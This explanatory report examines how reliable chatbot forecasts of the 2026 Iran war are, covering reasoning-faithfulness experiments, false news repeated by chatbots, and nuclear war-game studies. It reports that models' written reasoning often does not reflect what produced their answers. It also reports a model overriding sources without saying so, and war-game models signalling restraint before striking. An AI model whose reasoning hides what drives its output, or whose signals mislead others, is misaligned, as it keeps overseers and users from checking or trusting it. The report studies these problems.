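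Sarfati and colleagues warn that these rates, which look much better than the 23% from the first experiment, are not directly comparable with it because the denominators differ. The articles also differed. Claude wrote each fake article to push the model towards a particular mistake, so the article probably contained a striking claim that no other source made. A real article may only add a little weight to what four others already report, and this can easily influence a model's forecast without appearing in its reasoning. This suggests that the reasoning behind a war forecast is more likely to reveal the influence of a single dramatic report than the gradual influence of many similar ones.

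Showing the fake article in the reasoning is useful because readers can look it up. But the model treated nearly any plausible article as strong evidence, so its reasoning was badly mistaken even though it accurately showed what produced the number. Whether public chatbots also repeat false reports depends on how they choose their sources.

### Answering without reasoning

If a model's written reasoning produces its forecast, preventing it from reasoning should change the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. They inserted an empty reasoning section followed by the marker that opens the answer, which forced the model to answer immediately. They then compared these answers with the ones it gave after reasoning normally.

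The forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two sets drawn from Al Jazeera's news. The stated confidence hardly changed either. On the main test, confidence with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The accuracy gain was smaller on the other sets.

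Reasoning changed a third of the answers but hardly improved them. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning in only 4% of cases, kept it in 72%, and apparently moved to a different wrong answer in the remaining 24%. The right answer was usually not among the candidates the model was considering, so weighing them could not have produced it.

The researchers also measured how widely the model's probability was spread over possible answers before it reasoned. On the third of the questions with the least spread, the model was right about 56% of the time after reasoning. On the third with the most spread, it was right 13% of the time, and reasoning had raised its accuracy by only about four percentage points. They conclude that questions of this second kind need more evidence rather than more reasoning.

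The 67% should be compared with how much the model's ordinary answers vary. In the smaller model, 66% of runs gave the most common answer at the most repetitive setting, and fewer did at every other setting. So a forced answer may resemble the usual answer about as closely as another ordinary run would, though the two figures come from different models and are calculated slightly differently.

The reasons could still be accurate if the model settled on its answer before writing them. It processes all the articles before it writes anything, and it could give the right weight to the right facts at that stage. A doctor may likewise recognise an illness at a glance and afterwards list the symptoms that revealed it. But the experiment undermines the idea that the model was still deciding as it wrote.

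Earlier research on small models suggests that a model's initial preference can shape its written reasoning. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how strongly three models favoured each option in multiple-choice questions before any reasoning. When Mistral-7B, the model they studied most closely, strongly favoured an option at the start, its reasoning was shorter, focused more on explaining that option and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the others. It was also more likely to keep its initial answer. Reasoning helped all three models considerably with mathematics, where one went from 24% to 53% correct, but it helped less with common-sense questions. Forecasting war relies on judgement and background knowledge, so it is probably closer to the common-sense questions.

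### Inside the model

While a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to compute the next word. A probe is a small program that researchers train to read something specific from these numbers. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the model's answer would be right, without changing the model itself.

The probes gave more realistic probabilities than the model did. Answers that Eternis-Forecaster 8B gave with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those it gave with 75% confidence were right only 44% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.3 points for the model's own figures and 4.4 points for the best probe. The probe's only advantage was in calibration, since it was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On news from Al Jazeera, probably the test material closest to reports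 of war, the gaps were wider, at 17.8 points for the model and 14.0 for the probe.

The researchers then checked whether a probe's reading of the model's internal state changes when an article changes the forecast. Across the 1,792 cases in both experiments, changes in the probe's reading and in the stated probability had a rank correlation of 0.565 and went in the same direction 83.6% of the time. In the 107 cases where the written reasoning stayed the same, they still went in the same direction 78.5% of the time. So the model's internal state often reflected a change that didn't appear in its written reasoning.

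The paper calls the probes "lie detectors", which claims too much, because nothing in the experiment indicates an intention to deceive. The probe estimates whether the answer is right, and the stated probability is the model's own estimate of the same thing. Both come from the same activations, so they would naturally move together even when a shift is pure chance. The probes' 0.565 also isn't directly comparable with the 0.215 for written reasoning, because it includes the fake articles, which probably caused larger shifts, while the 0.215 covers only the removed articles. And although a probe can show that something changed, it can't identify which article or argument was responsible.

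Using a probe requires access to the model's internal numbers, which the public doesn't have for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The companies that make these chatbots could use probes to produce better-calibrated percentages. Probes also worked on two general-purpose Chinese models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, whose stated confidence was off by more than 25 points on average. But the researchers tested the faithfulness of written reasoning only on the small forecasting model, and they didn't test any deployed chatbots.

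### Larger models

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises studies that cast doubt on written reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found signs that larger models' reasoning may be less faithful to how they reach their answers. Turpin and colleagues, also in 2023, showed that models frequently followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning, and Chen and colleagues found the same in 2025. A market price or an expert's estimate can work like such a hint when a chatbot comes across it while searching the web for news of a crisis.

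More recent tests on larger models have had mixed results. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) examined 16 models on tasks such as judging the tone of a text and solving mathematical problems. The researchers tested whether removing one step of the reasoning changed the answer, and whether one step alone was enough to produce it. For OpenAI's o4-mini, removing a step changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% of the time on medical questions. A single step was almost never enough. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, removing a step changed the answer 54% of the time on mathematics. General-purpose models did much worse, and the researchers call their reasoning "decorative".

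That word may be too harsh for reasoning about a war. Someone who expects Iran to retaliate may have five good reasons, any four of which would be enough. Removing one would not change their conclusion, although all five contributed to it. In a chain of calculations, every step depends on the one before, which could partly explain why the test gives better results for mathematics.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines cases where a model should follow a source but departs from it. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts, the model argued that the source was misinformation before departing from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning that it was overriding the content. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful of the three. According to the paper, Claude's pattern is the more dangerous, because someone monitoring the reasoning without knowing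 the original instruction would see only what looks like responsible caution. A user who asked for a forecast knows what she asked, so she can see that Claude has dismissed a report and decide whether it was right to. If the model overrode the report without mentioning it, as in GPT-4o's most common failure, she could not check that decision from the reasoning.

These tests suggest that faithfulness depends heavily on the model and the task, though none of them involved forecasting and most of the models they covered have since been replaced by newer ones. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, two papers from 2025 found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer right. A model can't easily multiply long numbers without writing down the steps, so the written steps are the calculation. The forced answers suggest that models seldom need written reasoning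 to produce a forecast. If that is also true of larger models, a chatbot's reasons for a percentage deserve less trust than the steps it writes out for a multiplication.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also mentions a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues, which found that models often continue to reason long after settling on an answer. This agrees with the forced-answer experiment, but the two findings are not fully independent, since Sarfati and Boppana co-wrote both papers.

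### Reasons that fit the number

Prophet Arena, the test that compared models with prices on Kalshi, also rated the models' reasoning. A language model scored it from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria, including how well the prediction matched the reasons. The last column of the table gives the Brier scores from the main test.

| Model | Match between reasons and prediction (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
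|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.97 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.67 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.39 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.37 | 0.219 |

The best and worst models are the same in both columns, but Gemini comes second for matching its reasons and fourth for accuracy. As a check, Yang and colleagues had people rate 170 of the predictions, and the raters' marks differed from the judge's by less than half a point on average. The middle three models' marks differ by only 0.28, so their order may not mean much.

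The judge saw a text and a number and decided whether they fit together, so high marks here are not evidence that the reasoning is faithful. A model could copy the market price from its input, write a good argument for it, and get an excellent score. A poor match is more informative, because reasons that point to 30% can't fully explain a forecast of 70%.

### Claude and the treaty

In the study of the Iran war, Claude's answer about the Non-Proliferation Treaty seems to be a mismatch of this kind. Claude wrote that Iran was "unlikely to make a formal, explicit withdrawal" in the near term because this would invite immediate escalation, yet its score implies a probability of 66%.

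Claude's figure of 66% assumes that the researchers counted the outcome as "no", but they don't print how they counted it. If they counted it as "yes", Claude's score of 0.34 would mean a probability of 34%. Gemini's score of 0.05 would mean 95% if the outcome was "no" and 5% if it was "yes". Li and colleagues quote Gemini's argument that the regime saw the treaty as a liability, and they criticise Gemini for overestimating the chance of withdrawal. That criticism makes sense only if Gemini said 95% and the outcome was "no", so Claude's figure must have been 66%.

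Claude's 66% may include steps short of leaving the treaty, since the researchers asked about withdrawal "from nuclear non-proliferation commitments", which is much broader. Iran could bar inspectors or break its promises on enrichment and still remain a member. The question also had no deadline, while Claude's sentence was about the near term. Claude could consistently have given formal withdrawal a 20% chance and lesser steps alone another 46%, for a total of 66%. Or its answer may have contained several percentages, as its answer on retaliation did, and the researchers may have picked one that Claude meant for something else. The paper prints only part of the answer, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the reasoning was unfaithful.

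It does show that the words and the number can give very different impressions. In their discussion, Li and colleagues describe the question as whether Iran would "formally withdraw", and they contrast Claude's caution with Gemini's mistake. Someone who read only this passage would think Claude had got the question right, while someone who saw only the scores would conclude that it had got it wrong, though less badly than the other four models.

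### What the user sees

A chatbot's user may see the chain of thought, a summary of it, and the explanation in the answer, depending on what the company displays. Some products hide the chain of thought or show only a summary. A summary may leave out something that influenced the number, such as a market price, even if the chain of thought mentions it.

The answers that Li and colleagues print in full illustrate the difference. Qwen's text includes second thoughts and drafts, and it quotes a source's 90% for another event before settling on 90% itself. The other four models' answers are polished explanations with clear headings or lists, and they don't show how the model chose between, say, 80% and 85%. Even Qwen's text begins with "a thinking process that leads to the suggested analysis", which sounds partly written for a reader.

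The order of an answer also matters, because reasons that appear after a percentage can't have influenced it. Kimi's answer on retaliation gives "approximately 85-90%" in its second sentence, before its five numbered arguments, although the researchers had asked for the probability at the end. GPT-5.4 put its figure last, but it had already called retaliation likely in its first sentence. Unless these models had reasoned out of sight beforehand, their arguments justified a judgement they had already made.

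Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, warn that reasoning models' false statements can seem more credible because the text around them is structured and coherent. A percentage at the end of a well-organised analysis seems more credible for the same reason, whether or not the analysis produced it.

### What written reasons are still good for

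Many errors in a chatbot's reasoning are worth finding even if the reasoning is unfaithful. A reader can check whether a quoted statement is real, whether a precedent happened as described, and whether the answer deals with the right event and deadline. If the text relies on a false report, the forecast needs rechecking, since the model may have relied on the report. The experiment with fabricated articles suggests that this kind of check would often succeed. The absence of such errors is weaker evidence, because the number may still have come from something the text doesn't mention.

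Users can also run a simple version of the faithfulness test. *Position* (2026) describes a method in which researchers change the factor presented as decisive in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. For example, a chatbot might give a strike a 70% chance and name the arrival of two aircraft carriers as the main reason. The user can paste the same news into several new conversations, leaving the carriers out of half of them, with web search turned off so that the chatbot can't find the original reports. If the average stays near 70% without the carriers, they probably weren't the main reason.

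## What sources do the answers rest on?

When a chatbot searches the web during a crisis, most of the pages it finds will be recent news reports, government statements and social media posts. Some contain forecasts by officials, commentators, betting markets or other chatbots. An error in any of these pages can affect the chatbot's estimate, and so can the lack of recent news when search is turned off.

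### A war missing from the training data

Opper, a company that offers access to many models through one interface, runs a public site where visitors put multiple-choice questions to several models at once. One visitor's question, *predict a date for ending the Iran war*, allowed only the answers yes and no, and all six models chose no. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote that "there is no ongoing 'Iran war' as of current knowledge". Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 also wrote that no such war was clearly under way, and GPT-5.4 wrote that the question didn't specify which conflict. Only Sonar Pro, a model from the search company Perplexity, described the fighting.

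Opper doesn't date the poll, but Sonar Pro's answer refers to reports from 10 to 20 March 2026. Grok therefore denied the war at least ten days, and probably nearly three weeks, after it began. In *About the AI Roundtable*, Wunderlich explains that the models in a poll answer separately and without standing instructions, but not whether they can search the web. Only Sonar Pro's answer has numbered references to search results, so the other five models almost certainly couldn't search.

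Unless its input contains the date, a language model tends to answer as if the present were the end of its training data. In Opper's *When is Trump's war in Iran likely to end?*, a debate from late March, Grok called Trump "president-elect", although he had taken office in January 2025. Grok had access to Sonar Pro's summary of the news, because the models in this debate could read one another's answers. It dismissed the summary as "a fictional scenario" and chose the shortest option, one week, on the grounds that a fictional war would end immediately. Someone who saw only the votes could mistake this choice for optimism about peace talks.

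This is little evidence about Grok as most people use it. The versions that The Jerusalem Post questioned in February gave a date that depended on the talks in Geneva, so they evidently had access to current news.

In the same debate, GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and Kimi all predicted that the war would last more than a year. Their answers cited Iran's size, its allied militias and the length of earlier American wars, facts that were already available in 2024. Wunderlich writes that agreement among five leading models is a stronger signal than any single answer. But these four may have agreed partly because they all lacked the same news.

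### Old pages among the new

Search supplies current news, but it also returns older pages. In the late-March debate, Sonar Pro wrote that the war was in its second week and, in the same sentence, cited an announcement Trump made on 24 March, when the war was in its fourth week. The model had probably combined an article from early March with a newer one. Claude then repeated the mistake and used it as a reason for a forecast, writing that talks in "week two of a conflict" rarely lead to a quick end.

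Chatbots make similar mistakes about simpler facts. In May 2025, Microsoft's Copilot told a Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and that he had died on 21 April. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the British fact-checker Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually right, but on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister. Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

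Gemini made a less obvious error when Full Fact asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted July's 2,316 from a running total of 14,526 and got 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the total ran to 1 August, so the result wrongly included that day. A chatbot that works out its own base rate for missile attacks could miscount in the same way, and the result would look like an official figure.

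### One report, many headlines

News agencies such as Reuters sell the same report to many outlets, which often publish it under their own headlines. A search may then return five articles that all depend on one reporter or one anonymous official.

Suppose, with invented numbers, a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and an outlet with its own evidence is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. The odds start at 1 to 9. One report raises them to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. Three independent reports raise them to 27 to 9, or 75%. But if two of the three outlets copied the third, the chance should stay at 25%.

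A language model doesn't normally make this calculation, and the articles in its input may not show which outlet copied which. In the study of the 2026 Iran war, the researchers' software removed only articles with duplicate titles, so several versions of one Reuters report could have reached the models.

A false story about Chinese cargo planes shows how such repetition can mislead chatbots. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, social media users claimed that China had secretly flown military aid to Tehran, citing a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 that showed a plane of the Luxembourg airline Cargolux above Iran. The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au reported the story. Talbot and Olson (2025) report in *AI False Claims Monitor* that their employer NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, looked up the flight numbers and found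 that none of the planes had entered Iranian airspace. Flightradar24 and Cargolux confirmed this.

Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether the flight data showed that China had sent the planes. Six repeated the claim as fact. Perplexity's account on X wrote that "multiple credible reports" confirmed the landing, but those reports relied on the same misread data. Lin notes in *False Claim that China is Supporting Iran in the War* that the story also seemed plausible because China and Iran have long been partners.

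NewsGuard asked about a fact, so its test doesn't show how the story affected any forecast. But a chatbot that believed the story would have had a reason to raise its estimate of the chance that China would join the war. In the experiment with fabricated articles, a forecasting model usually followed the fabricated article.

### Posts on X

Grok can draw on posts from X, where many false claims about a war first appear. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examines how X's users used Grok to check claims during that war, although xAI did not design it mainly for this. NPR (2025) reported that DFRLab analysed more than 100,000 posts from the first three days and found that Grok's checks referred to Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to posts, which are useful only once someone has written them. Grok's account also endorsed the story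 about the cargo planes and said the cargo was likely to be military equipment.

### How often chatbots repeat false claims

In NewsGuard's full test for June 2025, the 11 chatbots repeated false claims in 28% of 330 answers, corrected them in 60% and gave no real answer in the rest. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) again found a rate of more than 28% in January 2026, using ten new claims. Because the claims change each time, the similar rates don't prove that chatbots failed to improve. They also don't show how often chatbots are wrong about ordinary questions, since NewsGuard chooses claims it already knows to be false. NewsGuard also sells data to AI companies, so it has a financial interest in the problem.

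Six chatbots did better in July 2026. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. On average the chatbots, all with web access, corrected the falsehood about three quarters of the time. They left it unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The short AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both.

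NPR's results are probably too favourable as a guide to the first days of a war. Some of the stories had been circulating since December, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked all of them. The question about the cargo planes came only six days after the claim. NPR also cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools are wrong more often when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, which is common just after an attack.

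Chatbots sometimes keep giving wrong information after a correction is published. Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims before and after it published articles debunking them. After its article on some AI-generated images of Earth came out, Grok and one Gemini model used it and answered correctly, but two other Gemini models still got it wrong.

### Do the cited pages support the answer?

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) tested news answers more broadly. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced it with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of four chatbots in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any opinions the chatbot had added.

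| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing problem. The other three chatbots' rate of sourcing problems averages about 18%. The study's design may have contributed, because every question asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own reports where possible, and Gemini often credited the broadcaster without linking to any of its reports. The broadcasters judged the answers and also had a stake in the results, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Accuracy differed much less between chatbots, with significant errors in 18% to 22% of each one's answers.

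Leaving sourcing aside, 46% of answers to "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. Among answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations. Misquotation is a particular concern for forecasts of war, which often depend on the exact words of a threat, since "will respond" commits a government to more than "reserves the right to respond" does.

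The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Among the BBC's answers alone, the share with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two tests. Newer models may have improved further, but the EBU seems to have had no newer results by July 2026, when it was still quoting those from 2025 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

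Some of the problems are hard to notice without opening the links. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found "ceremonial citations", references that make an answer look well researched but don't support its claims. A Georgian broadcaster found that when Perplexity saw nothing on the broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk gave a Nazi salute, it concluded that according to the site he had not. A chatbot that made the same mistake about a crisis would treat a lack of reports of troop movements as a report that no troops had moved. The EBU's companion guide for developers also lists syndicated content attributed to the wrong source, which can make one agency report look like several.

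Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis checked individual claims in Google's AI summaries and found that the cited pages didn't support about one in nine, NPR reports. Only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. Google replied that a summary can draw on several pages. If unsupported claims were spread at random, a summary with ten claims would have a 69% chance of containing at least one, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69. They probably cluster in certain answers, so the real chance is likely to be lower.

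Few people would find these errors by themselves. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports a survey in which only 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to its sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The gap is partly because many respondents don't use chatbots for news at all.

These studies all checked factual answers, but a forecast needs further checks. Links can support every fact in an answer without supporting the 35% estimate at the end. An auditor would also have to check whether any cited page gives a probability, whether that probability is for the same event and deadline, and how old it is. Qwen, for example, quoted a 90% estimate before giving 90% as its own. The quoted figure came from a real article, but it was ten days old and referred to a different event.

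### Language and country

Chatbots can search in languages the user doesn't read, which is useful in a foreign crisis. The digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield told NPR that a chatbot had found him a Turkish refutation of a conspiracy theory, the only one that existed.

The language of the question can also influence the answer. In a study in *Nature*, described by NPR, researchers asked models about China's government and leaders in Chinese and in English. The answers in Chinese were more positive, and the researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. They attribute it to the governments' control of the media, which affects the text models are trained on in that language. Iran's government also controls much of the country's press, so a question in Persian about Iran's strength or intentions might produce a different answer than the same question in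 English. But the study measured attitudes to governments, and a more flattering description of a government doesn't necessarily imply a higher or lower estimate of the chance of war.

State media reach English-language answers too. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that evaluators at Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and found that all four routinely relied on foreign state-owned outlets. A Russian ministry's website is a reasonable source for what Russia threatens to do, but a poor one for whether its last attack succeeded. NPR found that chatbots cite foreign state-owned outlets about as often as search engines list them. In its test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to correct a falsehood than in those where it succeeded. The sources may have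 caused the failures, or reliable reports on those stories may have been harder to find.

A model's country of origin made no obvious difference in the study of the 2026 Iran war. The two Chinese models' estimates of the chance of an American strike fell within the range of the three American models'. But this comparison covered only one question, and all five models were supposed to receive the same articles. Chinese and American chatbots that run their own searches could differ more.

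### Forecasts that someone else has already made

A chatbot that searches for news about a war will also find predictions. When Sonar Pro answered the question about an end date, its search results included "weeks" from the American energy secretary, "four to six weeks" from the White House and "mid-2026" from a journal. The two shorter forecasts came from the same government, which was fighting the war and had a reason to promise that it would be short. In the late-March debate, Sonar Pro chose one month, partly because Trump had claimed that the war was "wrapping up". In Opper's *When will the US/Israel war with Iran end?*, from about the same time, it chose May to August and emphasised that the strikes continued. Different search results could explain the change, but the options also differed.

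Market prices are a better source than officials' promises, and a chatbot can simply repeat those prices. The comparison with Kalshi's prices, described earlier, doesn't show how much the models did this, because accuracy doesn't measure how much weight a model gave the price in its input.

Researchers could measure the weight directly by changing the price and leaving everything else alone. Suppose a model's forecast f is a mixture of the market price m and the estimate b that it would make from the rest of its input:

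f = w × m + (1 − w) × b

If raising the price in the input from 20% to 40% raises the average forecast from 26% to 41%, the price has a weight of w = 15/20 = 0.75. The weight would be 1 if the forecast always matched the price and 0 if the price had no effect on it. Each forecast should be an average over many runs.

A chatbot may be right to give a market price a large weight, since traders often know more than a few news articles contain. But when the chatbot and the market agree, they may be a single source. The chatbot may also copy a price for a different question. A week before the war, Polymarket's price for an American strike by the end of March was about three times its price for one by the end of February. An article that quoted the March price without its deadline could lead a chatbot to overstate the risk for the following week about threefold. Before asking for a probability,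 a user can ask the chatbot to list every forecast it found, with its author, date and deadline, and then open the links.

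## Do chatbots lean towards predicting war or peace?

When chatbots estimate what real governments will do, their forecasts show no consistent lean towards war or peace. Models have often been aggressive in a different task, in which they play the leader of a country in an invented crisis and choose what to do. News reports often confuse the two tasks, and headlines about the aggressive choices can give the impression that chatbots also expect wars.

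### Playing a leader

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the Cold War. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. Nine were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline built into the story.

Both players moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. It picked from a list of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. For his analysis, Payne gave each action a value from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions in words. To imitate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the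 player whose action it had changed.

| Model | Nuclear threats or signals | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are meant for use on the battlefield, and strategic weapons for use against the enemy's homeland. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents. It had chosen lesser nuclear actions, and the software raised them to the maximum, so the last column makes it look worse than it was. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

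Many readers will have seen this study's 95% figure, which the paper gives as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or signals. The university's announcement, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), also gives it as the share with nuclear threats, but Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gives it as the share in which the models used nuclear weapons.

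The table's percentages also let us estimate how many games included actual nuclear use. They fit 14 appearances per model, if a game between two copies of the same model counts as two appearances. On that count, Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 appearances, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9, a total of 32. Each game has two players, so nuclear weapons were used in at least 16 of the 21 games (76%) and possibly in all of them. In *It's so over*, Belshaw cites a blog post in which Payne says they were used in almost all games, so the figure in Axios may be about right after all.

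The models differed in how closely their actions matched their signals. Gemini did what it had signalled only half the time. Claude acted as it had signalled in 84% of its less serious moves, but in the range that includes the first use of tactical weapons, it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 signalled restraint, acted with restraint, and lost every game against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75%. Payne describes one of these games as a surprise attack by a model that had built up a reputation for restraint. On the final turn, though, GPT-5.2 signalled a large nuclear campaign and chose one, before an accident turned it into all-out war. Its opponent was surprised because it had learned to ignore such signals.

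In more than 650 choices, no model used any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender.

### Where the escalation comes from

The design of the games probably accounts for some of this. Payne's scenarios included threats to a regime's survival and fear of a first strike, and at least one included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. The accidents could only make things worse, and 86% of games had at least one. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the rest of the scenario, because each deadline was part of a particular story. There were also no human players for comparison, and people in war games are more inclined to act than real leaders are.

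Payne cites two earlier studies, both from 2024, with similar results. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models tested in both studies are now several generations old.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the same result from their own game but didn't get it at first. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute, and the AI players set their own goals. The players avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. When League and Dawson finally told Red to resolve the dispute on its own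 terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had argued on the same website, War on the Rocks, that models escalate because their training text contains a lot of deterrence theory and coercive strategy and much less about backing down. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives cause the escalation instead. They ran each version only a few times and say that their results can't settle the matter. Their game also differed from Payne's in assigning no goals at first and in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. The two explanations could both be true, since an order to win might start the escalation and the training text might supply the methods.

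### From playing to predicting

A prompt that asks for a forecast shouldn't tell the model to win. A model playing Iran's leader chooses a move meant to serve Iran, while a forecaster has to allow for the chance that the real leader is cautious, badly informed or overruled. So the answer to "You are the Supreme Leader. What do you do?" is a move in a game, even if it reads like a prediction.

One forecast in the study of the Iran war can be compared with Payne's games. After the damage to the Natanz nuclear site, Li and colleagues asked chatbots whether nuclear weapons could be used in the conflict. Nobody used them, so the chatbots' probabilities can be calculated from the published scores.

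| Company | Used tactical nuclear weapons in Payne's games | Chance given to nuclear use in the Iran war |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64% (GPT-5.2) | 8% (GPT-5.4) |
| Anthropic | 86% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Google | 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 15% (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the model versions differ and a war with Iran is unlike a contest between two nuclear superpowers. Still, Anthropic's model used nuclear weapons most often in the war game but gave the lowest estimate of their use when forecasting. A model's behavior in a war game therefore seems to be a poor guide to its forecasts.

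The models in Payne's games had to predict each opponent's next action. On average, GPT-5.2's predictions were 43 points too peaceful on his scale, Gemini's were 55 points too aggressive, and Claude's were 6 points too aggressive. Although all three models were willing to use nuclear weapons, their predictions erred in different directions. Part of the difference may come from the opponents they faced. Gemini often played against GPT-5.2, whose restraint in the open-ended games was easy to underestimate.

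### How long would the war last?

On 27 February, the day before the first strikes, all five models in the Iran study expected a fairly quick and clean resolution. GPT-5.4 described a narrow nuclear deal mediated by Oman, with technical talks in Vienna to follow. But the models also gave an American strike a chance of 75% to 90% that day, so their expectation of a quick resolution is not clear evidence of a lean towards peace.

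Much of the contradiction comes from how the question was worded. Li and colleagues asked for "the most probable pathway to de-escalation or resolution" and a realistic timeline. Any direct answer to that describes some kind of peace, just as a direct answer to "How might this get out of hand?" would describe a war.

By 6 March the models had a week of fighting to base their answers on, and Li and colleagues summarised those answers as follows. The dates in the last column are the forecasts counted forward from 6 March.

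| Model | Forecast on 6 March | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | First real de-escalation in 2–4 weeks, then a frozen conflict | 20 March to 3 April |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Formal framework in 6–12 weeks | 17 April to 29 May |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | High-intensity pressure for 4–8 weeks, end of hostilities in 3–6 months | 3 April to 1 May, 6 June to 6 September |
| Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 | De-escalation in 4–8 weeks, then a frozen conflict | 3 April to 1 May |

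The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 8 April, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026). The date fell within Qwen's and Kimi's window, five days after GPT-5.4's closed and nine days before Claude's opened. Peace talks in Pakistan then failed, and on 12 April Trump announced a naval blockade of Iranian ports. He later extended the ceasefire indefinitely, but fighting flared up again from 1 to 11 June, as The Indian Express' *From February strikes to peace* recounts. In mid-June the two governments agreed to end military operations and negotiate for 60 days. The agreement soon broke down, and ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) reports that by 9 July American forces had completed a second round of strikes in retaliation for attacks on commercial ships.

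Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) reports that in mid-November the blockade was still in place and the talks were deadlocked, though Trump was holding off from new bombing. GPT-5.4's forecast of a pause after one or two months, followed by a long frozen conflict, describes this well. It had also expected the ceasefire to be messy, indirect and negotiated. The formal framework Claude predicted came about two weeks late, if it meant the June agreement. The end of hostilities Gemini predicted for June came on time but lasted less than a month.

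This is a respectable result, but it covers only one war. The windows were several weeks long, the models gave no published probabilities for them, and all five drew on much the same news.

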